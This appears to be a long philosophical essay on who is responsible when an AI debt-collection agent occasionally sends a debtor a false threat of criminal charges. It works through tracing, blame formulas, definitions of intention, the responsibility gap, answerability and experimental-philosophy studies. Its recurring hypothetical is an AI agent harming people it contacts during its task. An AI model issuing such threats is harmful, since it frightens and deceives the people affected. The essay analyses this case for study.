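Hilbert can accept all this, because he thinks it is enough for liability that people's deliberate decisions made this category of output a foreseeable risk, even if no one intended the specific output.

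Philosophers have debated a similar idea. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, begin with two widely accepted excuses: that a person could not help what happened, and that they did not know it would happen and could not have been expected to. A drunk driver may be unable to help swerving, but we can trace his responsibility back to when he was in control and chose to drink. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objects that people often could not have known at the earlier moment what their choice would lead to. In one of his examples, Jeff sets out as a teenager to become a jerk and years later treats people badly as a result. The teenager could not have foreseen those particular incidents. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it is enough that he could foresee that sort of behaviour.

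Mara's case has the same structure. She cannot control the letter once the agent is running, so any responsibility she has for it must trace back to starting the run or to how she set the agent up. If Fischer and Tognazzini are right, she can be responsible without having foreseen that this debtor would receive this threat.

It is hard to decide how broad the category should be. In UNAWARE, Mara could probably have foreseen that an AI agent might send *an improper letter*, but perhaps not *a false threat of criminal charges*. By widening or narrowing the category, we can make any harm count as foreseeable or unforeseeable. Hilbert partly addresses this by also considering whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This suggests choosing the category to match the precaution. Reading the letters would have caught improper letters of every kind, so if we blame Mara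 for not reading them, it should be enough that she could foresee an improper letter.

### What changes over many runs

A risk that is small on each run can become close to certain over many. The formula for Mara's drafts applies to runs too. If each of n runs independently has a probability p of producing a threat, the chance of at least one threat is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 2% per run, the chance of at least one threat is 87% over 100 runs and 99.8% over 300, enough runs that Mara should expect about six. Large companies face much bigger numbers. Hilbert cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show signs of psychosis or mania. At 20 billion messages a week, that is 2 million a week.

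Mara can be this confident only if she knows the rate. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to threaten debtors in 4% of runs or in none. Her probability of a threat on one run is still 2%, but her probability of at least one threat in 300 runs is only about 50%, because extra runs make no difference if the agent never threatens anyone. A principal who has only a rough idea of the rate should therefore be less sure of the long-run result than the formula implies.

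If Mara does know the rate and schedules 300 runs, her case is much closer to that of the man pumping poisoned water, because she expects the harm and goes ahead anyway. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading of his case, she would intentionally have debtors threatened without intending that they be threatened.

There are good reasons to say that Mara knows about the threats but doesn't intend them, even though tort law can treat "substantial certainty" of a harm as intent. If all 300 letters turned out to be polite, she would be relieved and her plan would have worked perfectly, whereas someone who intended a threat would think the plan had failed. If near-certainty amounted to intention, every large carmaker would also intend to kill people, since a company that sells a million cars can be almost certain that someone will die in one of them.

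Mara's knowledge is also general. She knows that some debtor will receive a threat, but there is no debtor of whom she knows this.

Her knowledge may depend on how she divides up her decisions. If she decides each morning to start one run, no single decision makes a threat likely. But after 300 working days, she will have sent as many letters as if she had scheduled them all at once. It would be odd if she could avoid knowing about the harm by deciding in small steps. If she plans to keep using the agent, we should probably judge the plan as a whole.

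### Measuring blame

Even if Mara does not intend the threats, she could have made them less likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this thought into a number between 0 and 1. They compare the action a person took, a, with an alternative they could have taken, b. The first step is to find how much more likely the action made the bad outcome:

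d = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if b))

The second step is to reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction made Tom's death certain, but we do not usually blame him. If c(a) and c(b) are the costs of the two actions, the degree of blameworthiness relative to b is:

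d × (N − max(0, c(b) − c(a))) / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and cost matters less as N increases. A person's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any available alternative.

Suppose Mara runs her agent at temperature 1, where the chance of a threat is 2%. She could have lowered the temperature to 0.5, where the chance is 0.04%, without any drawback. The table gives her degree of blameworthiness, relative to that alternative, for at least one debtor being threatened.

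| Runs | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.04% | 0.0196 |
| 100 | 87% | 3.9% | 0.83 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 11.3% | 0.885 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 98.2% | 0.018 |

The figure is tiny for a single run and high for 300 runs. Suppose that N is 100, that lowering the temperature costs Mara 10 because the reminders become duller and work less well, and that reading all 300 letters costs her 40 but would catch every threat. The figure is then 0.885 × 0.9, or about 0.80, relative to lowering the temperature, and 0.998 × 0.6, or about 0.60, relative to reading the letters. Her degree of blameworthiness is the higher of these, 0.80, so what counts most against her is that she didn't take the low-cost precaution of lowering the temperature. If her software does not let her set the temperature, reading the letters is the only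 alternative left, and her degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.60.

The last row of the table looks wrong because Mara is about as blameworthy for 10,000 runs as for a single run, even though she should expect 200 threats at the higher temperature and only 4 at the lower one. The problem is that we chose "at least one threat" as the outcome, which was almost certain at either temperature. If we choose "more than ten threats" instead, her degree of blameworthiness is above 0.99. We therefore need to consider how many harms occurred, not only whether any did.

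Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes use the probabilities a person should have had in mind rather than the ones he did. A doctor who never read a drug's warnings may think it is safe, but they would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warnings. Similarly, in UNAWARE, we would use the odds that Mara should have known, which depend on how much testing we can expect of her. If the problem occurs in 2% of runs, even 35 trial runs would have only about an even chance of revealing it.

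Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects that the definition can imply that no one is to blame. If ten members of a firing squad shoot, and each is sure that the others will, none of them makes the victim's death more likely, so each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0. Beckers instead requires people to make the outcome as unlikely as they can and, where they cannot affect its likelihood, to avoid causing it themselves. Under this requirement, if several creditors all used agents that were almost certain to threaten the same debtor, none of them could excuse themselves by pointing out that he would have been threatened anyway.

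### Defining intention when results are uncertain

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) quotes a standard textbook on multi-agent systems that calls the search for one "the road to hell". Several have still proposed definitions that apply to uncertain results.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner begin with what a person is trying to affect. A doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor was trying to affect whether the patient lived, since he would not have operated if it made no difference to that, but he did not intend the death. They therefore say that someone intends a particular result if they meet three conditions:

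1. They act in order to affect the matter in question.
2. They think the result is possible.
3. No other result they think possible would be better for them.

Mara starts the run to affect which letter the debtor gets. In ACCEPTING, the best result for her is a polite letter, so she does not intend the threat. In HOPING, the best result is a threat, so she intends one even though it is unlikely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are uneasy about such cases. Their definition implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5 million top prize, and they think it is more natural to say the person *hopes* to win it.

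Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, identify two faults in this definition, using the example of a program that recommends videos and tries to maximise how long a person watches. The best possible result for the program is that the person falls asleep with the app running, but the program cannot influence whether this happens. The 2018 definition implies that the program intends this result anyway. It also implies that the program does not intend the person to watch the recommended videos, because that result is only second best, even though it was the program's whole reason for recommending them.

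Ward and colleagues propose a different test, in which a person intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under some other action would make that action just as good for them. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. But if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

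To deal with chance, they apply the test separately to each way the random factors could turn out. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal gets through and a submarine follows it, the spy intentionally caused the submarine to enter the minefield. If the signal is lost and the submarine wanders in at random, he did not, because it would have entered whatever he did. Mara's random draw is different, because without her run there would have been no threat.

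The test has no minimum probability. Ward and colleagues follow the researcher Hal Ashton, who argues that a minimum would let people attempt unlikely crimes as often as they liked. The legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes, has no minimum either. Duff holds that people intend a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

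In HOPING, the test clearly implies that Mara intended the threat if she used the agent only because it might threaten the debtor. If the threat would have gone out on the same unlucky draws whatever she did, she could just as well have written the reminders herself.

The answer is less obvious if she also wanted her invoices paid and would have used the agent in any case. Suppose she could have the payment, and everything else she wanted from the agent except the threat, without starting the run. If she would then not start it, the threat was not part of her reason, and she did not intend it. But if she would still start it for a one-in-fifty chance of a threat, she had two reasons that were each sufficient, and she did intend the threat. We would miss the second reason if we considered only whether she would have typed the same instruction without hoping for a threat. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner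 designed their own definition to handle cases like this, including one in which a man plants a bomb to kill two people and either death would have been reason enough.

This is compatible with the view of the philosophers who hold that no one can win a lottery intentionally. Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* someone acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. One can consistently say that Mara started the run with the intention of threatening the debtor but did not threaten him intentionally, because she succeeded by luck.

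In ACCEPTING, Mara does not intend the threat, however many runs there are. Bob likewise did not intend to destroy Alice's car, even though he was certain that he would. But Ward and colleagues note that lawyers also recognise *indirect* intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. That somebody gets threatened would be such a side effect over 300 runs, but not over a single run.

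*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the same test to the design of AI systems, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason the system has its structure. This is much narrower than the view that people intend the whole range of outcomes they set up. Under this test, developers who use random sampling to make a model's writing more varied intend the variety, but not the threats the model occasionally writes as a result.

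### Inferring intention from behaviour

These definitions depend on a person's reasons, which other people cannot observe directly. Ward and colleagues therefore also propose guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it stopped hinting once the user had said the word. A similar test might work on Mara. If she keeps sending the agent after debtors she knows have already paid, getting paid is not her only reason for using it.

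Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how close an AI agent's behaviour comes to making an event as likely as possible. Their "intention quotient" is:

(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P is the probability of the event given what the agent does, and P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest probabilities the agent could have achieved. A quotient near 1 is evidence that the agent was trying to bring the event about. The difference between P_max and P_min is the "scope of agency". If it is small, the agent had too little influence over the event for the quotient to be strong evidence.

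They designed the measure for systems such as self-driving cars, but we can apply it to Mara. Suppose her only choice is the temperature, which she can set anywhere between 0.5 and 2, so that the chance of a threat ranges from 0.04% to 12.5%. A temperature of 1 gives a quotient of about 0.16. This is some evidence that she was not trying to produce a threat, since she could have made one about six times as likely. But the evidence is weak, because her scope of agency is only about 12 percentage points. The quotient is also the same in HOPING and ACCEPTING, because she does the same thing in both.

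## The view that principals answer for outcomes they did not intend

In UNAWARE, Mara does not know that her agent ever sends threats, so none of the definitions so far implies that she intended one. But the debtor has received a false threat of criminal charges in her firm's name. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible for such harms. Others think Mara owes the debtor an explanation even if she did nothing wrong.

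### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people are responsible for the consequences of what they do only if they meet two conditions:

1. Knowledge: they know the particular facts surrounding their action.
2. Control: they can freely decide what to do on the basis of those facts, and they have suitable alternatives.

With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. The operator learns from the manual how the machine will behave, and in Matthias's view this transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle normally is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

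A manual can't tell users everything a machine will do if the machine goes on learning while they use it. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this, because the lift had changed the settings of its own program. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of the things such machines do to be responsible for them. Society could avoid this responsibility gap by giving up learning machines, but he thinks that is unrealistic.

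Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about a weapon that chooses its own targets and bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thinks we cannot hold the programmers responsible, because they built the weapon to make decisions they could not predict. He thinks we cannot hold the weapon responsible either, because we cannot punish something that cannot suffer. He also thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer who sent it into battle, because the officer did not control its choice. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to control but too young to be responsible. He believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

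Mara in UNAWARE seems to fail both of Matthias's conditions. The philosopher Fernando Rudy-Hiller's more detailed version of the knowledge condition, summarised in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), requires people to be aware of their situation, the consequences of their act, its moral significance, and a more permissible alternative. Mara knows that she is starting an agent but not that a threat could follow, so she has no reason to think that reading the letters first would be better. She also lacks control, because she chose the instruction but not the result of the draw.

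It is harder to show that the gap extends beyond UNAWARE. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to today's AI agents on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But responsibility doesn't require complete control. A driver on an icy road also lacks it, and we still hold him responsible for driving too fast.

Matthias also requires too much knowledge for responsibility. In a footnote, he considers the statistic that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, and dismisses it as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question" because it does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. If he were right, Mara would not be responsible in ACCEPTING either, since she knows only that 2% of runs end in a threat. But a drunk driver also knows only that he might crash, and we do not accept his uncertainty as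 an excuse.

Sparrow would probably agree about ACCEPTING, because he does not think that unpredictability alone creates a gap. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow adds that randomness does not make a machine autonomous. So if the threat was outside Mara's control only because of a random draw, and she knew the risk, she is in the same position as the officer. Sparrow's argument would apply only if the agent had chosen the threat in some stronger sense.

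### Responsibility for starting the agent

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that even autonomous weapons create no responsibility gap. The commander could choose whether to activate the weapon, and the harm would not have happened if he had not activated it. On this view, he meets the control condition and we can blame him for the harm.

Mara also chose to start her agent, but this does not show that she knew enough to deserve blame. Suppose a visitor rings a doorbell and the spark ignites a gas leak. The visitor pressed the button freely, and the explosion would not have happened otherwise, but nobody would blame him for it. We could blame Mara in UNAWARE only if she should have found out about the threats.

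Often she should have. But suppose Mara first tests the agent on 100 letters and all of them are polite, which has about a 13% chance of happening if the agent makes threats in 2% of its letters. Suppose too that 100 trials are as much as we can reasonably expect from a small firm. Mara then starts using the agent, and it threatens a debtor. She controlled whether to use it, but she was not at fault. Someone who thinks she is still responsible must explain why, and pointing out that she pressed the button is not enough.

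### Responsibility shared in full

Other people besides Mara were involved. The developers trained the model that gave the threat its 2% chance, and another company may have built the agent around that model. If they all had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, each might have so little that it hardly mattered.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects this picture. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who distinguishes being fully responsible from being solely responsible. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for the death, and neither can use the other's presence as an excuse. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead distributes responsibility for a weapon's actions through the military chain of command.

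Most harms from AI are more like a case in which both bullets are needed. In Kiener's example, Carol designed a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan fitted it with tyres that grip badly in the wet. One day the car mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, speeds up and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Mara's case is similar because the threat required both her instruction and the developers' model.

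The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that people in such cases are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution. The size of each contribution is hard to determine. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes more when one bullet would have been enough. If it means making a difference, each contributes more when both bullets are needed, because the victim would have survived if either assassin had not fired. Kiener thinks we can decide who must answer without settling this, because a person either is answerable or is not. A larger contribution may give someone a stronger reason to answer, or make it appropriate to ask them first.

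Ordinary judgements do not entirely fit this view. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants gave the human user lower ratings when the story also included a developer. They seem to have treated responsibility at least partly as something to divide between the two. This does not show that they were right to do so. If the debtor learns that the developers were careless too, he can also complain about them, but his complaint against Mara is no weaker.

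However, full sharing does not close the gap by itself. If Mara, the developers and the company in between all lacked the necessary knowledge and control, they would have no responsibility to share. Kiener therefore also needs to explain how someone can be responsible without being at fault.

### Kiener's argument for answerability without fault

Kiener's account concerns answerability rather than blame. He argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

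1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

He calls this *strict* moral answerability because, like strict liability in law, it does not require fault. But it exposes a person only to a demand for an explanation, not to punishment or a duty to compensate.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver is answerable to the child's parents because he caused the death and, like every driver, had an obligation to guard against accidents. The driver must acknowledge his part in what happened, explain it from his side, and assure the parents that he took care. It may be enough to say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control.

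Kiener defends this by building on an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but cannot, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver took every precaution to keep pedestrians safe, but the precautions failed. Kiener concludes that the next best thing is to give the parents an answer, and that the driver therefore owes them one, because dismissing the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would disrespect them and add to the harm.

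The difficulty with this argument is that the father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver arguably did. If the driver's only obligation was to drive carefully, he fulfilled it and has nothing to make up for. But he also had a reason not to run over a child, which is why he had to drive carefully. He did not manage to act on that reason, so Gardner's idea can still apply.

Kiener presents his account as the best explanation of such cases rather than as a proof, and others explain them differently. David Enoch thinks the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but can and should *take* responsibility by an act of will. Both views imply that the driver should speak to the parents. But on Kiener's view the parents already have a right to an answer, which fits better with the thought that he would wrong them by refusing to give one.

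Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the account to the principals of AI agents and base a scheme of human oversight on it. They argue that the obligation to guard against harm comes with a person's role. Anyone who collects debts should guard against making false threats, and Mara still has this obligation when she gives the work to an agent. She also contributed to the threat by starting the run, so she is answerable for it even if she tested the agent on 100 letters and found nothing wrong.

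Baum and colleagues argue that a victim's right to an answer does not depend on whether the principal can reconstruct the agent's reasoning. So the debtor can ask Mara to account for her own conduct even if nobody can explain why the model wrote what it did, and Mara can answer without explaining the random draw.

Being answerable does not determine what the answer will be. Baum and colleagues describe several possible replies, which the table applies to Mara.

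| Reply | What it claims | An example from Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The agent did not cause the harm | "Somebody else sent that letter" |
| Exemption | Her role did not require her to guard against this harm | "You slipped on the letter in your hallway" |
| Justification | There was nothing wrong with what happened | "You did owe the money, and the reminder was polite" |
| Excuse | Something went wrong, but she is not to blame | "I tested the agent carefully and saw no threats" |

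If none of these is true, she can only admit what happened and apologise, and she may deserve blame. After a false threat, Mara can offer the excuse if she was careful, but not if she had done no tests.

### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. One sign that a harm reflects someone's judgement is that it would make sense for them to review and change how they decide. The lorry driver has nothing to change, so Shoemaker says that the driver is not answerable.

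Baum and colleagues also report a more specific objection from Shoemaker. To be answerable, a person must have access to the reasons against what they are doing, which requires both the ability and the opportunity to respond to them. Nobody has that opportunity if the harm is unforeseeable. When the careful Mara types her instruction, nothing suggests that a threat might follow, so she cannot respond to the reasons against sending one.

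Kiener replied in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), and Baum and colleagues adopt his reply. He accepts that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to reasons, but he distinguishes a *situational* opportunity, which is a chance to notice a reason and respond to it at the time, from a *prior* opportunity, which is a chance to take precautions against the type of harm in question. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against the harm, because people take precautions for those reasons. When Mara tested her agent, she was responding to the reasons against threatening debtors, even though she did not foresee this threat.

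Kiener's view resembles the idea that we can trace a drunk driver's responsibility back to his decision to drink. But the driver was at fault in deciding to drink, whereas Kiener requires only that the person had an earlier chance to take care, even if they used that chance perfectly.

Shoemaker could reply that if Mara responded to the reasons as well as anyone could, there seems to be nothing left for her to answer for. Her earlier opportunity to take precautions explains why the debtor may ask whether she took them, but perhaps not why she owes him anything once he knows that she did. Kiener thinks the child's parents have a right to hear from the driver himself that he took care, even if they already know it. This seems right, but Shoemaker could call telling them a duty of decency rather than a form of responsibility. Kiener has therefore shown that people can be answerable for a harm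 they could not have foreseen on the day, but Shoemaker can still deny that they are answerable if they did everything right.

### What the account settles

If Kiener is right, we can decide whether Mara owes the debtor an answer without knowing what she intended. Her intentions and knowledge matter when we decide whether to blame her.

| Version | Did she intend the threat? | Does she owe an answer? | Does she deserve blame? |
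|---|---|---|---|
| HOPING | Depends on why she started the run | Yes | Yes |
| ACCEPTING | No | Yes | Probably, unless she had a good reason to take the risk |
| UNAWARE | No | Yes | Only if she should have found out |
| SELECTING | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The account also shows that the argument for a responsibility gap is ambiguous. Matthias first says that a responsible person is either someone who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or a proper target of reactions such as resentment. He then applies the same conditions of knowledge and control to both. These conditions are plausible for resentment, since it would be unfair to resent Mara, who was careful. They are much less plausible for explanation, because she can tell the debtor what she meant to do and what she believed about the agent. So there may be outcomes for which no one is to blame but someone is still answerable.

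### Whether an answer is enough for victims

An explanation may not satisfy the debtor. He was frightened by a threat that should never have reached him and may want someone to suffer for it, but strict answerability does not provide anyone to punish. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites John Danaher's work on *retribution* gaps, which concern punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a similar worry about military robots, that there will be nobody we can appropriately punish.

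Kiener replies that an absence of responsibility is a gap only if we need someone to be responsible. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, and this isn't a gap. He challenges his critics to explain why we would still need blame if people reliably answered for the harms they caused. He does not rule out blame, since asking people to answer for a harm may reveal that someone was at fault.

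This is a good reply in the case where Mara was careful. If she did nothing wrong, the debtor has no right to see her punished, however much he wants it. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, asks whether people should sometimes overcome the desire to blame rather than satisfy it. The post also notes that blame can help people defend the values they share, which is a reason to keep it. But blaming someone who respected those values would be a strange way to defend them. The debtor may also have a claim to compensation, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate question.

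Answering for one outcome also limits what Mara can say about the next. She can tell the first debtor that she had no idea the agent sent threats. If she then restarts the agent unchanged, she cannot tell the second debtor the same thing, because she has moved from UNAWARE to ACCEPTING. So even if a demand for an answer does not justify blame, it can lead to blame later.

The objection is more serious when the principal is powerful. A large company could send the same apology to thousands of people, or not reply at all, and a moral right to an answer is worth little to a debtor who cannot make the company give one. Matthias has since told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

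Kiener himself worries that too many people will be answerable. Nobody could question everyone who contributed to Mara's agent, but he thinks picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force. Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer to answer, since others could then hold that person answerable without injustice.

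The debtor need not wait for someone to volunteer an answer. Mara is the obvious person to ask first, because the letter came from her firm and she had an obligation to him in particular. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people often treat an agent's owner as the responsible party anyway. Asking her before the developers is only slightly unfair to her, because answering is a small burden. But an answer that burdens her less is also less likely to satisfy the debtor.

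## Experiments on how people judge lucky success

Philosophers who disagree about HOPING often appeal to what most people would say about a lucky shot or a lucky roll, and researchers have been asking the public about such cases since the 1990s. Cova's *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* reports an early study which found that people expect an intentional action to involve awareness, belief, desire, intention and skill. Mara has no skill at making the draw produce a threat, so by this standard she did not threaten the debtor intentionally. But later experiments found that people often overlook a lack of skill, especially when the result is a death.

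### Lucky shots

A 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe used stories about a man named Jake. In one pair, Jake aims at the bull's-eye because he wants to win a rifle contest. In the first version he is an expert and hits it. In the second he is a poor shot, his hand slips and the bullet goes wild, but it hits the bull's-eye anyway. In another pair, Jake aims at his aunt because he wants to inherit her money, and he kills her with either a skilled shot or a wild one.

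Malle, in *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, repeated the experiment with about 300 students and varied the verb in the question about the aunt. The table gives the percentage of people who said Jake did each thing intentionally. Knobe's figures are as Cova reports them.

| What Jake did | Experiment | Skilled shot | Lucky shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the bull's-eye | Knobe | 79% | 28% |
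| Killed his aunt | Knobe | 95% | 76% |
| Hit the bull's-eye | Malle | 90% | 30% |
| Killed his aunt | Malle | 100% | 100% |
| Shot his aunt | Malle | 90% | 84% |
| Hit his aunt's heart | Malle | 95% | 49% |

In Knobe's results, luck lowered the figure by 51 points for the bull's-eye but by only 19 for the killing. Perhaps people care less about luck when an act is wrong. Malle suggests another explanation, which he and Steve Guglielmo later developed. A bull's-eye is a tiny target, but a bullet can kill a person in many ways, so if Jake intended only to kill his aunt somehow, a wild shot that hits her still does what he intended. This explanation fits the answers about her heart, a much more specific target, where luck lowered the figure by 46 points, almost as much as for the bull's-eye.

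These answers also depend heavily on how the act is described. When the shot was wild, everyone said the shooter killed the victim intentionally, but only about half said the shooter hit the heart intentionally. People might likewise answer differently if asked whether Mara *put pressure on* the debtor or *threatened him with criminal charges*.

Malle tested whether people say "intentionally" only to keep a murderer from escaping blame. He let some students answer that Jake did not shoot his aunt intentionally but still deserves full blame. Nobody chose this answer after the lucky shot. 68% said there was no doubt that Jake shot her intentionally, while nobody said the same about the lucky bull's-eye.

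The chance of success cannot fully explain these judgments. In two stories by Nadelhoffer, a person guesses a ten-digit code, with one chance in ten billion of being right. Quillien describes one in which the guess stops a nuclear reactor from exploding, and participants judged that the person prevented the explosion intentionally. Pavese and Henne describe the other, in which the guess wins a lottery, and participants tended to deny that the person won intentionally. The codes are equally hard to guess, so the difference probably comes from what was at stake. A moral explanation would have to cover very good results as well as very bad ones. Lowe's view that we call Brown's killing with the revolver intentional only because it is wrong does not extend to the reactor story, since preventing an explosion is not wrong.

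### Better odds and a worse alternative

In the rifle stories, a more skilled Jake also has better odds. In *Probability and intentional action*, Ericson, Denison and colleagues (2023) separated skill from odds by using gumball machines, which require no skill. They ran five experiments with 1,410 participants in total. In a typical story, a girl wants a certain kind of gumball and gets one from a machine that dispenses them at random. People were more likely to say she got it intentionally if most of the gumballs in the machine were that kind.

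This is evidence against the view that a success must come from skill to be intentional, and it fits Shepherd's proposal to measure control by a success rate. However, Ericson and colleagues found that good odds were not enough for people to agree strongly that a success was intentional. People agreed more when there was a worse option to reject. Suppose Billy has only one machine, with mostly pink gumballs, while Suzy can choose between that machine and one with mostly grey gumballs. Both want pink, use the mostly pink machine and get a pink gumball. People were more likely to say that Suzy did so intentionally, although her odds were the same as Billy's once she had chosen.

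Ericson and colleagues think people want to see that the person did something to increase the odds. This result favours Mele and Moser's view of Mike, who had a 97% chance of winning at dice but could do nothing to improve it. Quillien explains the result by asking what would have happened if each child had wanted a grey gumball. Suzy would have used the other machine and probably got one. Billy would have used the same machine and probably still got a pink one, so his wish made less difference.

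Mara is like Billy if she has only one agent to choose from. She is more like Suzy if she turns down an agent that never threatens anyone and picks this one because it sometimes makes threats. But Suzy's choice made success likely, while Mara's would raise the chance of a threat only from zero to 2%.

### Actual odds and believed odds

In *Intentional Action, Folk Judgments, and Stories*, Mele and Cushman (2007) told participants about Earl, an excellent bowler who wrongly believes that the pins are stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. The pins are ordinary wooden ones, and he knocks them down easily. Most participants said he did so intentionally. People therefore seem to agree with Davidson that someone can do something intentionally without expecting to succeed, as in his example of the carbon copier.

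Ericson and colleagues tested the opposite mistake in a story about a girl who believes a machine contains mostly tasty gumballs, when most are disgusting. She gets a tasty one by luck. Most participants denied that she got it intentionally. The two results suggest that people care more about the actual odds than about what the person believes the odds are.

Pavese and Henne found a case where good actual odds were not enough for people to judge a result intentional. Jane is on a game show and presses a button that opens one of ten doors at random. She knows a car is behind door three, and that door opens. In other versions, somebody has rigged the button to always open door three, and Jane either knows this or does not. Pavese and Henne told similar stories about Joan, who pulls a lever that shoots a lethal arrow down one of ten paths, hoping to kill Bill on path eight. Participants rated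 their agreement that each result was intentional, from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree).

| Story | How the device works | Means (door three, path eight) | End (car, Bill's death) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane and three similar games | At random | −28 | −11 |
| Jane | Rigged, but she does not know | −20 | −8 |
| Jane | Rigged, and she knows | 44 | 43 |
| Joan | At random | −23 | 32 |
| Joan | Rigged, but she does not know | −29 | 30 |
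| Joan | Rigged, and she knows | 20 | 45 |

Rigging the device raised the chance of success from 10% to 100%, but had little effect on the ratings unless the person knew it was rigged. The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

The know-how view explains both cases. Earl knows how to bowl even though he doubts it will work this time, while Jane doesn't know how to make door three open. Quillien suggests another explanation, which he calls speculative. When people consider what else could have happened, they tend to replace unusual events with normal ones. They may therefore ignore the rigging and imagine a fair game, in which wanting door three to open rarely leads to it opening. Wooden pins are normal, so people have no reason to imagine Earl's pins being stone.

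Knowing how did not always eliminate the gap between ratings of means and ends. Pavese and Henne compared an informed and an uninformed Jane in one experiment with 598 people. Knowledge raised the ratings for both the door and the car, but they found no clear evidence that it narrowed the gap. In Joan's case, knowledge reduced the gap from 58 points to 25. Pavese and Henne accept that moral considerations explain some of the gap in her case.

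Jane's rigged button resembles the example in which Mara doesn't know that her software always uses the same seed and that this seed leads to a threat. The threat is certain, but judging by Jane's case, people would probably deny that Mara made it intentionally. If she learned what the seed does and ran the agent again, they would probably say that she made it intentionally.

A correct belief may not count as knowledge if the person has it only by luck. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) reports experiments suggesting that this kind of luck also makes people less willing to say that someone knew how to do something or did it intentionally. Mara would have this kind of luck if she correctly guessed, with no evidence, that a particular seed leads to a threat.

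### Whether the wish caused the result

Quillien explains most of these findings with the same idea he applies to Kraemer's puzzle. Quillien and German's *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (2021) proposes that a result seems intentional when the person's wish for it was a strong cause of it. If this is right, people should answer "Did he do it intentionally?" and "Did it happen because he wanted it to?" in much the same way.

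Quillien tested this in three studies. Participants rated both ideas from 1 to 7, and rated whether the person knew how to bring about the result and whether the action made it more likely.

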